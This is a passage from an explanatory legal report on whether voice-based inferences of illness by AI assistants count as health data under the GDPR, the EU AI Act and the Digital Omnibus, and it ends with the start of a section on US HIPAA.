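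### The definition and the ban

Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data "related to the physical or mental health of a natural person" that reveal information about that person's health status. Recital 35, which guides interpretation, extends this to past and future health. It includes disease risk and a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as well as diagnoses and treatment, whatever the source of the information. A prediction that the man asking about the pharmacy may develop Parkinson's disease is therefore health data, just as a neurologist's diagnosis would be.

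A guess can also be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), where an exam candidate wanted to see his marked script, the Court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as they relate to a particular person. The man is logged in, so a remark about his mood relates to him.

Article 9 bans collecting, storing and analysing health data unless one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) applies. Most of these are for particular institutions or situations, such as employment law, courts, public health and research. The exception for medical diagnosis and care requires a professional with a duty of secrecy, so it suits a clinic better than a consumer assistant. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is incapable of consenting. The maker of a general assistant is therefore mostly left with explicit consent.

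Companies usually justify using ordinary personal data by a contract with the user or by a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't outweigh. Neither is among the exceptions in Article 9(2). If the man's question counted as health data, the maker would need more than his request for the service to justify transcribing it.

### How the Court of Justice treats inferences

In *OT* (C-184/20, August 2022), the Court held that publishing a partner's name can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can work out the orientation by comparison or deduction. The case concerned the head of an environmental body who had not filed a declaration of private interests. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to file one that included the name of a spouse or partner, and the state's ethics commission published the declarations online.

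Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court rejected the narrower reading that the second group requires a more direct link, partly because Article 4(15) itself uses "reveal" for health.

*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, July 2023) began when Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook's owner to stop combining users' accounts with data on their activity elsewhere online unless they consented. Some of the sites they visited concerned subjects such as health, politics or gay dating. The Court held that collecting data on such visits and linking it to an account falls under the ban in Article 9 if this allows sensitive information to be revealed. The ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Facebook's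 data actually allowed this.

The same ruling narrowed the exception for data that a person has "manifestly" made public. The person must have chosen, with full knowledge, to make the data accessible to everyone. A lecturer who posts a talk online has made her voice public, but she probably has not made public an illness that she never mentions and that only software can detect.

*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024) is the closest of the three to a probabilistic guess. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon's marketplace. A competitor sued, arguing that he needed his customers' consent because their orders contained health data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, thought the orders were too uncertain to count as health data, since people also buy medicines for others or to keep at home. The judges held instead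 that an order is health data even if the medicine is intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability", but they did not say how high that probability must be.

The Court considered false information again in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025). Someone had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services on a Romanian marketplace site. The Court treated the advertisement as containing sensitive data although it was untrue, and held the site's operator responsible for detecting such advertisements before publishing them.

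### Wrong guesses and weak detectors

A wrong guess about someone's health is almost certainly still health data. If an assistant writes "possible depression" into the profile of a man who is not depressed, its maker has little room under *Meta* and *Russmedia* to argue that the label falls outside Article 9 because it is false. In a 2015 paper on health apps, under the law that preceded the GDPR, EU regulators said that conclusions about a person's health were health data whether or not they were accurate. If false labels were excluded, Article 9 would not protect people whom a detector wrongly labels as ill, even though they could lose an insurance policy over the label just as correctly labelled people could.

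A detector that performs at chance is a harder case, because the definition requires data to reveal something. How much a flag reveals depends on the detector's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s}{1-c}$$

With 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the fraction is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, which raised the chance of depression from 10% to 21% in the earlier example. For Audio-Reasoner, which flagged nearly all the Bengali speakers whether or not they had Parkinson's disease, the fraction is about 1.02. A flag from that model would raise a person's chance of having the disease from 10% to 10.2%.

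A company whose only detector performs at chance learns nothing about Parkinson's from a recording, so the recording hardly reveals the disease to the company. But a statement that a man has Parkinson's is a claim about his health, however weak the evidence, and an insurer who reads it can't tell how bad the detector was. The sensible reading is that whether a recording is health data depends on what someone could learn from it, while a statement is health data if it asserts something about a person's health. The rulings don't draw this distinction explicitly, so a company could still argue that a label produced at chance reveals nothing, though it would have to admit in court that its product doesn't work.

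Besides Article 9, the GDPR protects people against wrong labels by requiring companies to keep personal data accurate and by giving people a right to correction. A company could argue that "possible depression" accurately records its estimate. That argument is stronger if the company stores the probability with the label, and much weaker if it treats the label as a fact.

### One question, four stages

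When the man asks what time the pharmacy closes, signs of illness could be present in the stored recording, the numbers inside the model, the way the model answers, and what it tells him.

| Stage | Does the category plausibly apply? | How firm is the answer? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored recording | Usually not because of the voice alone | Moderately | The company that decides to keep it |
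| Internal representation | Doubtful, unless someone reads health from it | Not very | The company for whose purposes the model runs |
| Unspoken effect on the answer | Yes if a developer designed it, unclear if it is a side effect | Firm for a designed effect, otherwise weak | The company that offers the assistant, and the developer for its own training |
| Stated guess | Yes, if it names or clearly implies an illness | Firm | The company that offers the assistant |

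Whether a recording counts as health data depends more on the words than on the voice. A question about opening hours reveals very little, since people also go to pharmacies for things unrelated to illness. If the man asked whether the pharmacy had his levodopa in stock, the recording would almost certainly contain health data under *Lindenapotheke*, and so would a transcript. For the voice alone, the most useful comparison is in the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. The EDPB considers that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but that Article 9 applies once a company processes footage to deduce such data. A slight tremor on a phone call is a less clear sign of ill health than a wheelchair on video, so recordings kept to correct transcription errors should usually fall outside the category. The same recordings fall inside it if a company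 keeps them to train a depression detector.

Inside the model, the recording becomes lists of numbers. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues showed that a small classifier could detect dementia from such numbers in Qwen2.5-Omni, which supports the argument that they "allow" health information to be revealed. However, these numbers can't contain more about a speaker's health than the recording and any other input that produced them. In information theory, if $H$ is the person's health, $X$ is everything the model received and $Z$ is the internal representation computed from it, then

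$$I(H;Z) \le I(H;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the recording itself isn't health data, it is hard to see why a list of numbers that exists for a second should be. The counterargument is practical, because the numbers may make the information much easier to extract. It gains force if a company stores them, and it wins if the company trains a classifier to read health from them.

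The third stage is the most uncertain. If a developer trains a model to use simpler sentences with people who sound confused, the model is acting on an estimate of their mental state, and Article 9 very plausibly applies even if the model never says "confused". But a model might also become gentler with slow voices without anyone planning it. Under *Meta*, the lack of intent is irrelevant, but the processing must still allow health information to be revealed, and a slightly shorter answer about opening hours reveals none. The GDPR's general duty of fairness would still apply, and would be a better fit if people with Parkinson's got worse answers. The man would struggle to prove this because he hears only his own answer.

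"You sound depressed" is the clearest case of health data because it connects an identifiable person with a mental illness. Article 9 applies whether the assistant says it once or saves it to a profile. "You sound tired" is a weaker case. Tiredness may be a physiological state in the sense of Recital 35, but almost everyone is tired sometimes, so a single remark probably falls outside the category, though a year of dated remarks might fall within it.

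The GDPR places responsibility on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer assistant, that is normally its maker. This holds even if the maker never planned for the model to remark on a customer's health, because it chose to process the customer's voice with a model that could. If a clinic uses a developer's model on patients' calls, the clinic is the controller and the developer is a processor acting on its instructions. A developer that keeps the calls to improve its own models becomes a controller for that use.

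### Whether every recording becomes sensitive

If a voice can reveal illness and any possible inference is enough, then every voicemail, podcast and call-centre recording is health data. Shopping lists and photographs, which can show weight and skin disease, are health data too. The problem is worse for companies after *Meta*, where the Court held that the ban covers a whole set of data collected together if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate. Companies would have to ask for explicit consent constantly, and people would learn to agree without reading.

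*OT* and *Lindenapotheke* support this objection less than they first seem to. A partner's name or a medicine's listed uses let an ordinary reader reach a specific conclusion about a person. Neither people nor most software can do that reliably from a few seconds of a stranger's voice. A court could therefore accept both rulings and still find that an ordinary recording reveals too little to count as health data. But a test based on what a recording reveals would be unstable, because a better detector could turn an old, unchanged archive of recordings into health data.

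A purpose test would be more predictable, and in its example of video footage the EDPB already gives weight to what the company is trying to learn. But after *Meta*, purpose can't be a requirement in the EU. It can only add to the reasons for applying Article 9, which would therefore cover a company that analyses voices for signs of depression even if its detector is weak, and any company whose data plainly reveal an illness, whatever its aims.

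A company's control over what it collects also matters. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the Court held that Article 9's ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant checking links when someone asked for their removal. According to Europrivacy, the EDPB suggested in its guidelines on web scraping for AI training that this ruling may be relevant to sensitive data a developer collects incidentally. That could help a company that trains a speech model on millions of public recordings. The argument is less convincing for an assistant's maker, because it designed the microphone, the software and the account.

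Under the ICO's guidance in the UK, an organisation that can infer a sensitive trait with reasonable certainty is likely to be processing special category data. An educated guess doesn't count unless the organisation intends to make that inference or to treat people differently because of it. UK courts may consider *OT* and the later rulings but don't have to follow them, because the Court decided them after the UK had left the EU's legal system. An unplanned "you sound depressed" after five seconds of speech could therefore be health data in the EU but not in the UK. If the maker offered mood detection as a feature, the inference would count as health data in both.

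### Explicit consent and other people's voices

Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given, and for health data it must also be explicit. A clause in the terms of service that allows the maker to "analyse voice data to improve your experience" would not be enough. The maker would have to tell the man clearly that the software will look for signs of illness in his voice, what it will do with them and who will see them, and get his separate agreement to this. If the assistant refused to tell him when the pharmacy closes unless he agreed, his consent would probably not be freely given.

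Asking for explicit consent works for a product with a planned health feature. It doesn't work well for a general model, because the maker can't describe an inference that it doesn't know the model will make. The maker could ask users to accept any health inference that might arise, but that request would hardly be specific. It is more practical to stop the model from making unrequested remarks about illness. A user who asks "do I sound depressed to you?" has requested the inference himself, and the maker could ask for explicit consent then. He may still not know that the answer could go into a stored profile.

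The man also can't consent for other people whose voices reach the assistant, such as his wife speaking in the background or a friend whose message he plays. Under both *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke*, the protection extends to people other than the user or customer. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity may cover the man when he plays his friend's message at home, but it doesn't cover the company that provides the service or an employer who uploads a worker's voicemail.

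The GDPR may not cover a visitor whom the maker has no means of identifying, because information about an unidentifiable person is not personal data. The wife is easier to identify, since she lives at the address on the account. It would be simpler to analyse nobody's health than to analyse only the man's, because the assistant would have to recognise his voice to do that, and the biometric rules would then apply.

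### Automated decisions

An inferred illness does more damage when a company acts on it, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone insurance would qualify, but responding in a gentler tone almost certainly would not. If the decision is based on special category data, the company needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

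An insurer might buy a depression score from a voice analysis company and leave the final decision to an employee who nearly always follows the score. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The voice company would be subject to Article 22, even though the insurer is the one refusing the policy.

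The applicant could also ask how the score was produced. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), another credit case, the Court required a company to explain, in terms the person could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data. A developer whose model used a few hand-picked features could say that long pauses lowered the score. A score from an audio language model's internal representation would be much harder to explain, and the model's own account of its reasoning would be poor evidence, because such explanations were unreliable in the dementia tests.

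### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing several of these rules on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. A leaked draft from earlier that month went furthest on inferred health. It would have limited most special categories, including health, to data that directly reveals a trait about a specific person. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), by the privacy group noyb, shows the draft alongside the current law. The group warned that the final version could differ.

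Under that draft, voice recordings and the numbers inside a model would almost never have been health data. "You sound depressed" would probably still have counted, since it states the condition outright, but a pharmacy order like those in *Lindenapotheke* might not have counted. The Commission dropped the restriction before publishing its proposal, so the Court's broad reading remains in place.

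The published proposal instead added two exceptions to Article 9. One would allow biometric verification when both the biometric data and the means of verification stay under the person's sole control, as they might if the man unlocked his phone with a voice template stored only on that phone. This exception would not let anyone analyse his health. The other, in Article 9(2)(k) and 9(5), concerns the development and operation of AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission wanted it because anyone who trains on very large amounts of data will collect some sensitive information by accident, so a strict reading of Article 9 could make large-scale training permanently unlawful. The developer would have to avoid collecting such data, erase what it finds and, if erasure takes disproportionate effort, protect what remains.

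In February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, adopted Joint Opinion 2/2026. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they welcomed the biometric exception and the aim of the AI exception, but asked lawmakers to clarify the scope of the AI exception and require safeguards throughout a system's life. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they also wanted the words "incidental and residual" in the binding text, so that the exception would cover only data that is included by accident and remains. They firmly opposed a separate proposal to narrow the definition of personal data.

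Industry groups wanted more. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, argues that special category status should depend on "actual use, intent, and risk of harm" instead of the mere presence of sensitive attributes. On this view, the man's recording would not be health data until someone used it to learn about his health. CIPL's strongest point is that broad rules direct compliance work away from the uses that hurt people. Its emphasis on intent is weaker, because makers of general models can truthfully say they never intended most of what their models infer. Much would depend on whether risk of harm alone could trigger the protection.

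The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, spent most of 2026 revising the text. Latvia objected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. Under a compromise text in May, the AI exception would not cover data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A spoken question to an assistant is a prompt, so this limit would keep the man's voice out of the exception. By June, Denmark was complaining in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that little simplification was left for AI.

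On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on a negotiating position, document ST-14756-2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the current definition of personal data and allows sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, with safeguards. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, health data may appear in AI training data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

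These conditions would treat the four stages very differently. Signs of illness in training recordings could remain if the developer had not sought them and could not remove them. A developer that collected patients' voices to teach a model about depression could not rely on the exception. A model that told users they sounded depressed would seem to conflict with the rule meant to keep health data out of outputs. But that rule concerns data the developer already holds, and a new guess about a new user may not count as such data. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to suppress remarks about illness but doesn't require them to remove the model's ability to infer it.

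The Council's text also contains a new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. The article can't replace an Article 9 exception, so it would mainly affect recordings that don't count as health data. In *AI*, the group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" under which AI companies' profits would typically outweigh people's privacy. KIberblick gives a milder reading, in which companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object. Under both readings, companies would not need consent.

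A new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which a code or similar marker replaces each person's name, may matter more for voice research. According to KIberblick, such data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. A company that bought coded recordings of depressed patients could then argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The argument would be doubtful, because anyone with another sample of the speaker's voice and the right software may be able to identify them from the recording.

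The Commission had proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The data protection authorities feared that this would soften the ban in Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council had removed the change to the structure of Article 22 from its first compromise text.

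None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb describes the AI clause as having German support. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports a survey of 114 compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, who would have to apply the rules. Of these, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

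Rudl and KIberblick both expect Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can Parliament, the Council and the Commission begin negotiations, which could change any of these provisions. For now, the current Article 9 applies, together with the Court's rulings on inference.

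## Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and requires companies to tell people about some. Software that infers illness from a voice might fall under two of its categories, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their bodily or behavioural traits). The Act applies alongside the GDPR, so a company may have to comply with both for the same recording.

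### A wider definition of biometric data

Both categories depend on biometric data, which Article 3(34) defines as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" that relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, it doesn't require that the data allow or confirm unique identification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), lawmakers left this condition out so that the Act would cover systems that do more than identify people. The draft lists voice among the behavioural characteristics. If the assistant's maker measured pauses and pitch in the man's question about the pharmacy, those measurements would be biometric data under the AI Act, but not under the GDPR, because they could not identify him.

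The definition covers how people speak but not what they write. According to the draft, a system that infers emotions from typed text doesn't use biometric data, while one that infers them from typing rhythm does. A depression detector that analyses only written messages therefore falls outside both categories, even if it is more accurate than one that analyses speech. An audio language model receives the sound and the words together, so its maker could hardly argue that an inference was based only on the words.

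### Emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18 lists emotions such as sadness, anger and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

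Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). Under the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), "workplace" includes remote work and recruitment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

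Outside workplaces and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The 2026 draft gives the example of a call centre that analyses customers' voices to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. Another example is a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the results.

It is less clear how the definition applies to a general model that was not built to infer emotions. Three of the four commercial voice systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested could usually tell a distressed voice from a calm one when asked. A footnote in the 2025 guidelines suggests that being "capable of inferring emotions" may be enough for a system to meet the definition when a company puts it on the market. Taken literally, this would ban the sale of many ordinary voice assistants to employers. The footnote conflicts with the words "for the purpose of"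 in Article 3(39), which the same guidelines treat as relevant to the ban, so a court would probably give it little weight. The ban also covers use, so an employer who asks a general model how an employee feels would still break it.

### Whether depression is an emotion

According to the 2025 guidelines, "Identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition," so detecting Parkinson's disease, sleep apnoea or dementia does not count. Depression is also an illness, but the guidelines list detecting it among the uses of emotion recognition in healthcare. They also state that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited", which implies that such a system infers emotions.

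The two positions are compatible if "sick" means physically ill. The context supports this reading, because the remark about sickness is among the examples after the guidelines' discussion of Recital 18, which excludes *physical* states. Depression would then be both an emotional state and an illness. Detecting it from a voice would be emotion recognition, and the fact that it is an illness would matter only for the medical exception. Regulators will probably take this view, since the Commission has already applied it to workplaces.

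There is a reasonable argument that depression is not an emotion under the Act. An emotion can pass in minutes, while depression lasts for weeks, and a depressed person can sound cheerful on a call. The PHQ-8 questionnaire also asks about sleep, appetite and energy, which are closer to the physical states that Recital 18 excludes. However, among the pregnant participants, scores from Kintsugi's detector correlated more strongly with crying and sadness than with fatigue. The correlations were weak, but they suggest that this detector responds mainly to emotional distress.

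The European Commission considers general monitoring of employees' stress unlawful, as well as the use of workplace devices or digital assistants to measure anxiety from stress levels. It makes an exception where stress or lost concentration creates a specific danger, such as when someone handles dangerous chemicals, but the employer may not use the data to judge performance.

Fatigue is outside the definition of emotion recognition, although a slow, flat voice can be a sign of either fatigue or depression. A company could sell almost the same detector as a lawful fatigue monitor or an unlawful burnout monitor. The Commission says companies can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude", and the same should hold for calling low mood "tiredness". But if the software reported only tiredness, a regulator would have to show that the employer was using it to infer mood.

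### Health as a biometric category

Article 3(40) defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to specific categories on the basis of their biometric data. Article 5(1)(g) bans it when the aim is to infer race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, but the list doesn't include health. The ban prevents a company from selling a system that claims to infer callers' race from their voices, an example in the 2025 guidelines, but not one that sorts callers by signs of dementia.

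The high-risk list in Annex III is wider. Point 1(b) covers categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", which Recital 54 ties to the special categories in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, including health. The Commission's 2026 draft gives the example of a system that records how patients walk, infers their health and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease. Categorising people by age or gender is not high-risk under this point because neither is a special category.

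The draft has no example of illness inferred from a voice, but it treats gait and voice as the same kind of data. If a system that stages disease from gait is high-risk, one that stages Parkinson's disease from speech should be too. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reaches a similar view of tools that use physiological signals to monitor Parkinson's or detect dementia.

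| Inference from a voice | Emotion recognition? | Biometric categorisation by health? |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or dementia | No | Yes |
| Depression | Probably | Yes |
| Burnout | Probably | Probably |
| Stress or anxiety | Usually | Only if the result says something about health |
| Fatigue | No | Doubtful for a single reading |

Both definitions depend on a system's purpose, so they avoid the difficulty that a detector no better than chance creates under the GDPR. A company that sells a dementia detector that does not work is still selling a system for sorting people by health, and from December 2027 it will also have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

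Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's health, so a voice screening tool is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption. Having a doctor check every result doesn't change the high-risk classification. The Act separately exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which would cover many of the classifiers in the clinical studies until someone put them to another use.

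### Medical devices and wellness products

An AI system can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Osborne Clarke notes that European device law requires this for all devices above the lowest risk class and some within it. Software sold to screen for depression would normally need such an assessment, so it would be high-risk both as a device and under Annex III. Its maker would not need separate assessments, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the device-law procedure cover both.

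The Act also covers products that fall outside medical device law. An assistant marketed as a wellness product that "notices when you sound stressed" probably has no medical purpose and so is not a medical device, but it is still an emotion recognition system and therefore high-risk.

### What people must be told

Under Article 50(3), a company that uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it must do so no later than their first interaction with it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists a wearable that infers mood and a system that groups visitors by age as examples of systems covered by this duty. The duty therefore extends beyond high-risk systems, since grouping people by age is not high-risk under Annex III's biometric rules.

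The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activities. The man with the pharmacy question is therefore not a deployer of his phone's assistant. The company that makes the assistant probably is, because it runs the service. But if the software ran entirely on his phone, the company could argue that it had only supplied a product and that nobody owed him a notice.

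### Customers who repurpose a general model

Suppose an insurer licenses a general audio language model and instructs it to rate each caller's risk of dementia. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of its provider, the company responsible for the system's design and compliance. The insurer would have to assess the risks, document the system and show that it was accurate. Showing accuracy would be difficult because the audio models that Kabir and Munira tested barely beat guessing on Parkinson's disease, and results for dementia varied widely.

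The Omnibus requires the original provider to help such a customer by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Developers of general models have another reason to include that restriction. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's reading of the 2026 draft, says a general-purpose system may count as high-risk if its documents don't consistently exclude such uses. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a disclaimer isn't enough if the marketing encourages those uses. A careful developer will therefore exclude health inference throughout its documents and marketing. A customer that ignores the restriction would then have all the provider's duties without a right to the information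 needed to meet them.

### A call centre that scores its employees

Suppose a call centre runs its employees' side of every call through software that produces a weekly depression score, and sends high scores to the human resources department. The employer knows who is speaking, so the voice measurements are personal and biometric data. The Commission treats detecting depression in the workplace as inferring emotions. The practice is therefore very probably illegal now, even if employees agree to it, because the ban has no exception for consent.

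The employer might rely on the medical exception. The Commission says this exception covers therapeutic uses only for medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product complies with EU rules, and doesn't cover general wellbeing. It is unclear whether a CE-marked depression detector could qualify if its scores went only to a company doctor. Even then, the Commission would require the employer to show that the use was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. A confidential questionnaire is less intrusive and may well be more accurate, as the Beck inventory was in the Oldenburg test.

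The employer could also argue that depression is an illness and therefore not an emotion. If a court agreed, the software would be a high-risk system for categorising people by health. The employer would have to notify employees now and meet the high-risk duties later. It would also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and employees' consent is rarely valid because they are seldom free to refuse their employer.

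A third option would be to transcribe the calls and score only the transcripts. The Commission's examples of text outside the ban concern writing, and it hasn't addressed transcripts of speech. The employer could argue that the scoring model never receives a voice. But the whole system starts from a voice, and the 2026 draft treats linked components as one system when their joint output influences a decision about someone. That principle concerns the high-risk list, so it's unclear whether it extends to the ban. The GDPR would still apply, because a depression score is health data however it is produced.

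The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace doesn't protect a call centre's customers. The centre could analyse their voices for anger or distress if it told them, although the system would be classed as high-risk. The software would have to separate the two sides of each call reliably to avoid scoring employees as well.

### An assistant that comments on breathing

Suppose instead that the man is using the assistant at home and, after answering his question, it adds, "You sound out of breath." Breathlessness is a physical state, so the remark is not emotion recognition. It isn't biometric categorisation either if the maker never designed the assistant to sort people by how they breathe. The result changes with the maker's purpose:

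| What the maker designed the assistant to do | Likely category | Duties today | Added from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions; the remark was unplanned | Neither | Tell users they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious | None |
| Notice when breathing sounds anxious | Emotion recognition | Also tell people that it infers emotions | High-risk duties |
| Flag users who may have asthma | Categorisation by health, and probably a medical device | Also tell people about the categorisation, and comply with device law | High-risk duties |

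The maker could try to use the exception in Article 3(40) for features that are "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Commission's example is a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face. An asthma check would not qualify, because an assistant can give a pharmacy's opening hours without one.

If the maker used signs of anxiety to choose advertisements, the workplace ban would not apply. The 2025 guidelines list voice assistants and targeted advertising among the commercial uses the ban doesn't cover. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities could still apply, but only if the practice distorted someone's behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A user who bought a breathing app he didn't need would struggle to prove that these conditions were met.

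An employer that gave staff the version that detects anxious breathing would break the ban, unless anxiety created a specific danger in their work. The unplanned remark about breathlessness would probably be lawful even at work.

### Current duties and dates

The Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk duties but left the definitions of biometric data and emotion recognition unchanged. The proposal to amend the GDPR is separate and still under negotiation.

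| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on some biometric categorisation | 2 February 2025 |
| Notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

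The earlier of the two high-risk dates seems to apply to a depression screening tool that is both a medical device and on the Annex III list, though the Omnibus doesn't address this directly. The insurer in the example above would also not take on a provider's duties until December 2027, because Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act.

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement depends on each country having set up its authority. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for failing to give a required notice. For large companies, the higher figure applies. When one company develops both a general model and the assistant built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the assistant. National authorities supervise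 call centres that use someone else's system.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the Omnibus proposal in January 2026. Addleshaw Goddard reports that they worried about the delay to the high-risk rules and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed proposals to let companies that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption skip registration in a public EU database, and to move the duty to train staff about AI from companies to public authorities.

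Lawmakers kept the delay but retained registration in a simpler form. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a particular level. The regulators had also wanted tight limits on using sensitive data to test for bias. The final text lets more companies use such data for this purpose, but only where strictly necessary. A developer could use the data to check whether a depression detector fails more often on people with particular accents.

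The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems may still change. Jones Day expects a final version before the December 2027 deadline (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). In a separate review in May, the Commission decided it was too early to amend the bans or the high-risk list, but it is monitoring therapy chatbots and proposals to widen the ban on emotion recognition, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

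Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a voice screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption would be less useful for a general assistant, because its maker is likely to replace the underlying model often, and a new model could count as a significant change.

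## Health privacy law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, which protects health data regardless of who holds them. Legal protection for information about an inferred illness therefore depends mainly on who made the inference and where the person lives. In *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?* (Perrone, 2026), a lawyer at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology describes an "entire universe of companies" that collect health data outside the country's health privacy laws.

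### HIPAA

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds health insurers, firms that process medical claims, and care providers that bill electronically. It also binds their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them.

Suppose the man phones his hospital instead of asking his phone's assistant, and the hospital runs the call through a voice tool that flags "possible early Parkinson's". The flag is protected health information, because HIPAA covers what a hospital concludes about a patient as well as what the patient tells it. The tool's vendor must sign a contract that limits what it does with the call. The hospital can't sell the flag or use it for marketing without the man's written authorisation, and he can ask to see it and to have it corrected.

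But HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to ask him before analysing his voice, because providers may use patient information for treatment, payment and their own operations without specific consent. Kintsugi's alert, which was meant to be "invisible to the patient", could therefore have been lawful under HIPAA in a clinic that had given patients its general privacy notice. Patients also can't sue under HIPAA, which the federal health department enforces.

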